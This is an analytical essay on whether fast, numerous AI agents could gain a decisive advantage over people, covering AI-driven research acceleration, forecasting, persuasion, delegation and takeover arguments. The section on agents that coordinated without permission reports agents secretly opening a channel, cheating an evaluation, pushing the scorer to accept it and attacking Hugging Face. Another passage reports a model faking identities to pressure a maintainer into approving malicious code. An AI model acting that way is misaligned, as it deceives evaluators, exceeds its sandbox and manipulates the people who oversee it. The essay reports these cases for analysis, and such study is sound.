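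Copies waste effort when they try the same thing. If 1,000 copies each pick at random among 1,000 promising approaches, they will try only about 632 of them. A coordinator could cover all 1,000 by assigning one to each copy. Without a coordinator, copies of one model probably do worse than random choice, because their identical weights make them likely to pick the same few approaches.

Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. Suppose $N$ copies each estimate some quantity, such as the chance that a product will sell, and a manager averages the results. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of $\rho$, the average is as accurate as that of

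$$\frac{1}{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

independent estimators. This is Amdahl's formula with $\rho$ in place of $s$. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth fewer than ten independent ones, and extra copies add almost nothing. Shared mistakes would also defeat the voting used in the million-step Towers of Hanoi run. Different prompts, sources or models can lower the correlation, and a reliable outside check, such as a proof checker, can catch an error that every copy makes.

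### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Mathematics has such a check, and the most impressive result so far from running many copies came in that field. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can develop infinite speeds in a finite time.

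According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), on 1 September staff heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof.

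A group of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect each group's most useful findings, and shared them with the other groups. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a formal version.

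Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would total 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of nonstop work for one agent. The true total is lower because staff added agents along the way. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. Divided among 10,000 agents over the full 88 hours, that is 13 million tokens each, or 41 a second, which is an ordinary speed for a model. Each agent sent about three messages an hour, or one for every 48,000 tokens it wrote. The agents evidently used far more of their output for their own work than for talking to one another, which helps limit communication overhead.

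Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That is plausible, since 130 billion tokens would cost $7.8 million at the price Epoch AI calculated for Claude Opus 4.7, $60 per million output tokens.

It is much less clear how many of the agents were necessary. The Euler problem took at most 5,000 agent-hours, and OpenAI has not reported how 100 or 1,000 agents would have done on Navier–Stokes with the same hints and model. Many of the 10,000 may have followed dead ends or repeated one another's work. The model also improved during the effort, so we can't separate the effect of more copies from that of better weights.

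Earlier work by people also helped. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had realised that the outside force, a term most experts ignored, might offer a way to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement, working with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and using Anthropic's models. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations break down under an outside force.

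Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work. OpenAI accepts that the rumour turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and acknowledges that their result on the Euler equations with an outside force came first. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before it was released, and notes that its own Euler proof covers the case without a force. OpenAI can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

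The dispute affects how much the copies can be said to have added, because choosing a promising problem and approach is one of the hardest parts of research to divide, and a rumour that someone has succeeded makes the choice easier. The 88 hours show how fast a large group can search once it has a target, but they don't include the years mathematicians spent working out where to look.

### Agents that coordinated without permission

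OpenAI built the message system for the Navier–Stokes effort, but two months earlier, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents had set up an unapproved channel themselves. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises what METR and Redwood Research found about the week of 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation shared the channel. Within four hours, they had found a general way to cheat on the evaluation. They then worked together for several days to get the scoring software to accept it.

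noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, about 58 each. Around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the record of each agent's part is not fully reliable.

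The incident is better evidence that the agents were willing to coordinate than that coordination made them more efficient, because nobody measured how far they would have got separately. Still, they kept a joint project going for days without a human manager to divide the work or pass findings between groups. The channel allowed one agent's discovery to reach the rest without any change to their weights. An evaluator who treated the 1,200 runs as independent would therefore have misjudged both what a single agent could do and how likely many agents were to fail in the same way.

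However, about 500 of the agents stayed out of the attack, and at least one of them recognised that it was malicious and declined to join.

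## How could faster thinking become an advantage over human decision-makers?

A large, fast group of agents gains an advantage over people only if its thinking changes something outside the computer. The agents could help build better AI, foresee events that a rival misses, persuade people, or break into their systems. People could also hand decisions to the agents because waiting for a human takes too long. The evidence is strongest for AI research, where the company that builds the agents can use their results the same day without asking anyone.

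### Speeding up AI research

An AI company can set its agents to work on the next model. If they speed up the research, a better model arrives sooner and speeds up the research again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives figures for individual tasks. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026.

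Deciding what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases and Opus 4.5's in 51%. The test is biased in the models' favour because Anthropic chose only moments when it knew the researcher could have done better. The gain from one model to the next is still some evidence that the models' judgement is improving.

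Finishing individual tasks faster doesn't guarantee faster overall progress, so METR tried to measure overall progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

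The public evidence is weaker than that headline suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own benchmark index could be from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR had seen better evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement.

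In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report expressed this with less certainty, and that METR calculated from it that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life".

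The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, simple arithmetic gives about the same speed-up from AI, $1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7$. Less than three months earlier, the group had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4% in its most aggressive forecast. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

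Everyone who worked on the update now expects a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The table shows when the superhuman researcher would arrive according to their methods.

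| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
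| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because they rely largely on data from the same company over about one year. If METR's estimate or the staff's reports are too high, the error affects several rows.

### Can experiments keep up?

Researchers also have to test their ideas on chips, so doubling overall progress would take much more than doubling the researchers' speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) attributes model improvement to better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress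 grows only with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra's rough estimate rises to tenfold because the easiest discoveries also run out sooner.

Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain in informal polls in October, which seems to fit. But METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence, partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

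A better question is what researchers would give up to keep their AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, answers it with a model by Greenblatt, in which research labour $L$ and experimental compute $K$ combine as

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} K^{0.45}$$

If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, that would be worth $7^{0.55/0.45} \approx 11$ times the compute. Anthropic should then prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same formula, the latest models make researchers only about 1.3 times as fast. This figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed and comes from a different company, but neither difference seems likely to explain the whole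 gap.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli suggests that Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. Doubling experimental compute relative to its usual trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for such an expansion cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. Some of the added compute would still be an indirect effect of AI, because a company whose researchers produce more ideas has more reason to pay for tests.

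A longer-run worry is that quick thinking eventually stops helping if experiments don't grow with it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express total research effort as

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of compute and $\sigma$ measures how easily labour can replace compute, for example through a better choice of experiments. The table shows how much research effort grows if compute stays fixed and both inputs have equal weight.

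| Ease of replacement ($\sigma$) | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | Unlimited |

To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which means labour replaces compute easily. When they measured experiments close to the size of the best current models instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. Such experiments require more compute as models grow. Their economic model doesn't allow a negative $\sigma$, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, faster researchers would achieve nothing more without extra experiments.

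The data can't distinguish between the two. There are 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. But the result does show that what matters is how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Agents that could predict the result of a full-sized experiment from a small one would ease the bottleneck considerably.

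According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the cycle would keep accelerating without more staff or training compute only if a 1% improvement in algorithms raised the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. They calculate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and estimate that the actual figure is around 9% but rising. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the cycle would have to be five to ten times stronger. Both estimates came out in September, before METR's assessment, and neither rules out a large speed-up, because a cycle below the threshold still makes progress faster than it would be without AI.

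Even a superhuman AI researcher might not be better than people at running a government or a company. Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment provides no evidence on the step from the first ability to the second, which may require data from fields where results are slow and hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues likewise distinguish narrow gains in AI research from broad gains in the rest of the economy.

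### Forecasting and planning

Planning involves predicting what would happen under each option. An AI system that forecasts well and quickly could compare thousands of plans in the time a human committee takes to discuss three.

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Professional forecasters are a harder test, because an open contest attracts entrants of all abilities. On questions from May to August, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The gap had been about as small in spring 2026 but 20 points a year before that.

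Metaculus calculates these points from the logarithm of the probability that each side gave to what actually happened. A lead of 20 points means the professionals gave the actual outcomes about 22% more probability on average, and a lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3% more. Bots can also answer far more questions and revise every answer when news arrives.

A forecast is useful only if it changes a decision. If flood barriers cost $1 million to put up and would prevent $10 million of damage, officials should put them up whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 10%. If their own estimate is 30% and an AI's correct estimate is 60%, they should put up the barriers either way, so the better forecast makes no difference. It helps only when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 10%.

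Officials may also ignore a good forecast. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2023), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed national security professionals about why US intelligence agencies had not adopted crowd forecasting, although it often outperformed traditional analysis. The interviewees blamed bureaucratic politics, ignorance of the method and decision-makers who had little interest in probabilities. An equally accurate AI would face the same obstacles in those agencies. A trading firm or military staff that took the forecasts seriously could act on them at once, and the AI and its user would then share the advantage.

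Forecasting contests also test only predictions of what will happen, whereas a planner needs to know what would happen under untried options, often against an opponent who reacts. Nobody can score a forecast about a plan that was not chosen. The tie with professionals is therefore good evidence about forecasting but only indirect evidence about strategy.

### Influence and security

An AI without authority might still persuade the people who have it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment. Nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The set-up designed to be most persuasive shifted opinions by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Roughly 40% of the effect remained a month later in the conversations that the researchers followed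 up.

Packing the conversation with checkable claims did the most to make the models persuasive, and quick recall and fast writing make this easy. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little, and the models did not rely on any special psychological insight. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Voting intentions are harder to change. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans talked with a model that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.5. The effect on likely Trump voters is still about four times as large as the effect measured for political advertisements in earlier elections.

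Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk, but a campaign can't count on voters doing the same. If 3% of voters accepted a political conversation with a chatbot and a tenth of them changed their vote, 0.3% of the electorate would switch. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is useful, but rival campaigns can buy the same chatbots.

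Persuading a few well-chosen people may matter more than persuading millions of voters. Bot Mutiny reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. The case doesn't measure how persuasive the model was, but it shows why the experiments on voters may miss the main danger. The maintainer had the power to approve the code, and several fake colleagues can make one person feel outnumbered.

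In computer security, AI speeds up both attack and repair. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Fixing them then became the slow part. Finding a flaw takes only computing time, while a repair also has to pass tests and reach every machine that runs the software.

Defenders can end up worse off even when AI speeds up both sides. Suppose that after a flaw becomes known, a company takes 10 days to write a fix and its customers take 20 more to install it, while an attacker needs 25 days to exploit the flaw. Customers are exposed for 5 days. If AI lets the company write the fix in 1 day and the attacker exploit the flaw in 2, customers are protected on day 21 instead of day 30, but they are exposed for 19 days instead of 5.

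Defenders have an advantage of their own because they can search their code for flaws before releasing it, and a flaw removed then never needs a patch. Over time this could favour defence, but old software will stay in use for years. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers it a key question whether defenders can use such abilities before attackers obtain them.

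### Delegating decisions

People can also give AI power voluntarily, to avoid waiting for human approval, which running more copies of the AI can't speed up. Anthropic expects human review to limit its own research once Claude writes code faster than staff can read it. An automated reviewer already checks every proposed code change. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

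The choice to drop human review can be reasonable each time. Let $p$ be the chance that a decision is wrong, $q$ the share of errors a reviewer catches, $L$ the loss from an error and $w$ the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. Review pays for itself while

$$p\,q\,L > w$$

If the error rate is 1%, a reviewer catches 80% of errors and each error costs $1,000, review saves an average of $8 per decision, so it is worth keeping at a cost of $5. If a better model halves the error rate, review saves only $4 and a sensible manager drops it. Faster agents also raise $w$, because more of them sit idle waiting for review.

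Rare disasters change this calculation. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion would by itself make review worth $8,000 per decision. Yet after 10,000 decisions, there would be only a 1% chance that the manager had seen such a disaster, so a good record would be almost no evidence that the risk was absent.

Trading firms delegated decisions to machines long before language models existed, because slow traders lost money to fast ones. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied brief price gaps between two products that track the same share index. The typical gap's duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. No person can react that quickly. The profit from each gap hardly changed, so firms were spending money on speed mainly to keep up with one another.

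The dangers of fast automated trading became apparent on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. According to the US regulators' *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, an automated program was selling $4.1 billion of share-index futures in a nervous market. In one 14-second period, fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. An automatic five-second trading halt then gave buyers time to return. Two years later, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unwanted orders for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's systems had sent 97 emails referring to the error before the market opened, and that staff had not acted on them.

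The halt in 2010 suggests that people can keep control without approving each decision, provided they set limits in advance. This approach suits markets, where an exchange can stop everyone at once. It is less reassuring for two armies, or two AI companies in different countries, because no authority can pause them both, and each may fear that adding a human check will let the other get ahead.

In November 2026 AI leaders publicly debated how much decision-making to delegate to AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping humans in charge. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it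 "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

That distinction is sensible but hard to maintain. Allocating hospital beds, approving loans and choosing which research to fund are all tasks. A government that delegated enough of them would hand over much of its power without ever deciding to, and no single step would look like giving up control.

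The US and Chinese governments have endorsed human control in general terms. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. "Involved" could also describe one officer approving 1,000 AI recommendations an hour, with 3.6 seconds to consider each, which would make approval a formality.

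### Is ability the same as power?

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that faster thinking need not give AI an advantage over human institutions. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. In their account, people invent a method, then build products with it, then adopt those products, and faster invention does little to speed up the later stages. Electric power took nearly forty years to show up clearly in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

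Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital program for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Such failures make hospitals and regulators cautious. Developers of self-driving cars needed years of testing on real roads because they could not learn about rare accidents any other way. A system that thinks a thousand times faster would still have to wait for that experience.

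They argue that human power over the world has grown enormously through tools, knowledge and institutions, while human brains have barely changed in thousands of years. AI adds to those tools. Safety therefore depends on how much power a system holds, which people can limit even if its abilities keep growing. They can restrict its access, monitor and audit it, and build in automatic stops, as engineers do with other dangerous machines. Owners are also unlikely to trust a system with large matters if it behaves badly in small ones, because they would lose money.

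Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The summer tie on Metaculus is consistent with the forecasting prediction, but that prediction looks precarious because the gap shrank from 20 points to almost nothing within about a year. The persuasion experiments hardly test the second prediction, since participants gave up nothing by changing their opinion about a policy.

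Some organizations and professionals have adopted AI much faster than a comparison with electricity suggests. In about fifteen months, Anthropic went from writing almost all its code by hand to having Claude write 80% of it. An AI company faces unusually few obstacles to adoption, because it understands the product, can change its own procedures and doesn't need a regulator's approval. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) adds that professionals can consult a chatbot without waiting for their institutions to adopt one. A doctor who does so has changed how the hospital makes decisions, regardless of its official policy.

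Institutions also limit only the power that an AI is given. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without permission after their isolation had failed. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was an ordinary security failure, which better engineering can prevent. But their approach then depends on companies doing that engineering well under competitive pressure, and the incident is a reason to doubt that they will.

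Their case is strongest for medicine, courts and heavy industry, where physical work and legal duties slow everyone down. It is weaker for trading, software and AI research, where results arrive quickly and competitors punish delay. Slow institutions can limit the advantage of faster thinking, but they also take longer to respond to AI. Chan and colleagues warn that people may need just as long to understand a new technology and respond to it, even as AI research accelerates. If Anthropic's models really are improving at twice the old rate, then during the two years a law might take to pass, they will make what used to be four years of progress.

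## Would the advantage be decisive, and who would hold it?

A company whose research speeds up gains a lead over its rivals, but most leads are temporary. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough to let one project dominate the world. Under this definition, a project could have such an advantage and decline to use it.

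If a company's model finds more software flaws than any other model, the company leads in one field, perhaps only for the few months until a rival releases its next model. To make that lead decisive, the company would have to use those months to stop everyone else from ever catching up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the same standard to states, describing one with a decisive advantage as able to secure the outcomes it wants "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely.

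An advantage can be disastrous without being decisive. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) uses "major strategic advantage" to mean one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI system that could kill hundreds of millions of people but could not rule the survivors would have a major advantage, but not a decisive one.

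### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom reasoned that one project could dominate the world if AI rose quickly from human level to far beyond it, if the next project was far enough behind, and if the leader was willing to act.

If the rise took hours, days or weeks, the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else began. If it took decades, several projects would rise together and none would get far ahead. If it took months, the result would depend on the gap between projects. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the Cold War, including the atomic bomb and the first satellites. The slower superpower was between 1 and 60 months behind, and in three of the six cases the gap was four months or less.

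Even a short lead can be decisive if progress speeds up at the end. Bostrom imagined an AI that takes nine months to get from human level to driving most of its own improvement, and only three more to become vastly superhuman. A project with a six-month lead would then have a vastly superhuman AI three months before its rival's AI was driving most of its own improvement, and could use that time to disable the rival.

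So far, AI has advanced at the middle of the three speeds Bostrom describes. The longest time horizon METR measured grew from one hour to 27 hours in about twenty months, which is long enough for several companies to advance together. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on progress accelerating later, once AI does most of the research itself.

The leader's willingness to act is harder to predict. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack. Bostrom thought an AI might be less restrained. Few people would risk everything they own for an even chance of doubling it, but an AI that valued each extra unit of resources equally would have less reason to refuse a bet with favorable odds.

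The nuclear case is weak evidence of willingness to use an advantage if the United States couldn't have won anyway. Readers of Bostrom's book argued about whether it could have won in the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might not have defeated it.

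### A gradual rise and Kokotajlo's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that AI would probably transform the world before any project got far enough ahead to have a decisive advantage. He reasoned that people can usually build a worse version of a technology before a good one, and that a somewhat worse AI would have almost as large an effect. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period, which takes growth of about 19% a year, before it doubled in any single year. He thought a very advanced AI dropped into the world of 2018 would almost certainly have had a decisive advantage, but he expected such an AI to face rivals, armies and regulators with AI almost as good.

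The main counterexample is the human brain. Humans differ little from chimpanzees biologically but have vastly more power. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, whereas developers work directly on making AI useful and so will build useful intermediate versions.

A large capability overhang would weaken Christiano's case, because a new elicitation method could let a model skip several intermediate stages. But a prompt or a scaffold is easy to copy, so rivals with similar models would soon benefit too. The evidence from 2026 also favours Christiano so far, since the gains look more like a faster trend than a single leap.

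Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but argued that a modest lead could still be decisive. On several occasions since the Industrial Revolution, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as those 30 years were. Kokotajlo put the chance that some AI project would gain a decisive advantage in such a future at 30% or more.

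A project could build up such a lead even if the rest of the world discovered far more ideas in total. Everyone can use published ideas, so the project with the most unpublished ones is ahead. Kokotajlo also doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research. Soviet spies worked inside the American atomic bomb project, yet the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

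Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, published in January 2021, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The two are related by

$$\text{lead in years} = \frac{\text{ideas the follower lacks}}{\text{ideas the follower gains per year}}$$

If the follower lacks 1,000 of the leader's ideas and gains 1,000 a year, it is one year behind. If research then speeds up tenfold everywhere and the leader still has 1,000 private ideas, the follower is about five weeks behind. To keep its one-year lead, the leader would need ten times as many private ideas, which it can't get if most new ideas are public.

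The correction makes the leader's share of all research the important quantity. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a rise lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage, but he gave no calculation for that figure. Christiano agreed that "a major world power" could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not have to fight its government if it could take over the government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery".

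### What a six-month lead is worth

With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a model six months ahead has a horizon $2^{6/3.6} \approx 3.2$ times as long. The table shows this ratio for other leads at METR's older long-run pace, the present pace and a pace three times as fast as the present one.

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
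| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 1,024 |

If progress became three times as fast and the leader stayed six months ahead, the ratio would rise from 3.2 to 32, which is Kokotajlo's original argument. But if the follower lacked only the same ideas as before, the faster pace would shrink its lag to two months, and the ratio would stay at 3.2.

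A model with three times the horizon doesn't make its owner three times as powerful. Suppose the leader's model has a horizon of 27 hours and the follower's 8.5. On METR's S-shaped curve with a steepness of 1, the models complete 99% and 96% of one-hour tasks, a difference few users would notice. On 27-hour tasks, the leader's model succeeds half the time and the follower's 16% of the time. If someone can check the results, the follower can make four independent attempts at each task and also succeed about half the time. Spare hardware can therefore make up for a six-month lag on work that can be checked and retried, but not when only the first attempt counts, as in a surprise attack.

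Power also depends on factories, soldiers, money, allies and legal authority, which a time horizon doesn't measure. Kokotajlo compared military strength to chess ratings, where a player with 400 more points wins about 90% of the time. Nobody knows how many points a threefold longer horizon would add in a war or a struggle for control of a government. It might help very little against an opponent with nuclear-armed submarines, but a great deal against one whose defences depend on insecure software.

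### Secret models and fast followers

Comparisons of public models can understate the leaders' advantage. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November) that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The report relies on more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed. They described a debate inside both companies about whether to stop releasing new frontier models and keep them for internal use. The sources did not say how large the gap was, but an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

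These employees gave safety as their reason for holding models back, but secrecy also has a commercial benefit. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that a company whose model speeds up AI research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors. If only its own research sped up, the company would produce a larger share of the field's new ideas, and that share is what sustains a lead, according to Kokotajlo's correction.

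Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make a decisive advantage less likely. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's September 2026 estimate that Chinese open-weight models trail American models by about four months and cost far less to use. Four months is about a twofold difference in time horizon. If the American companies also kept their best models internal for six months, and the Chinese developers held nothing back, the true gap would be ten months, or about sevenfold.

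Secrecy gives the leading companies less of an advantage over one another than over outsiders, because two laboratories with equally good secret models have no lead over each other. Those outsiders include the governments and security teams that would have to defend against misuse. AI Frontiers suggests giving cyber defenders early access, so that they can repair flaws before attackers get comparable models.

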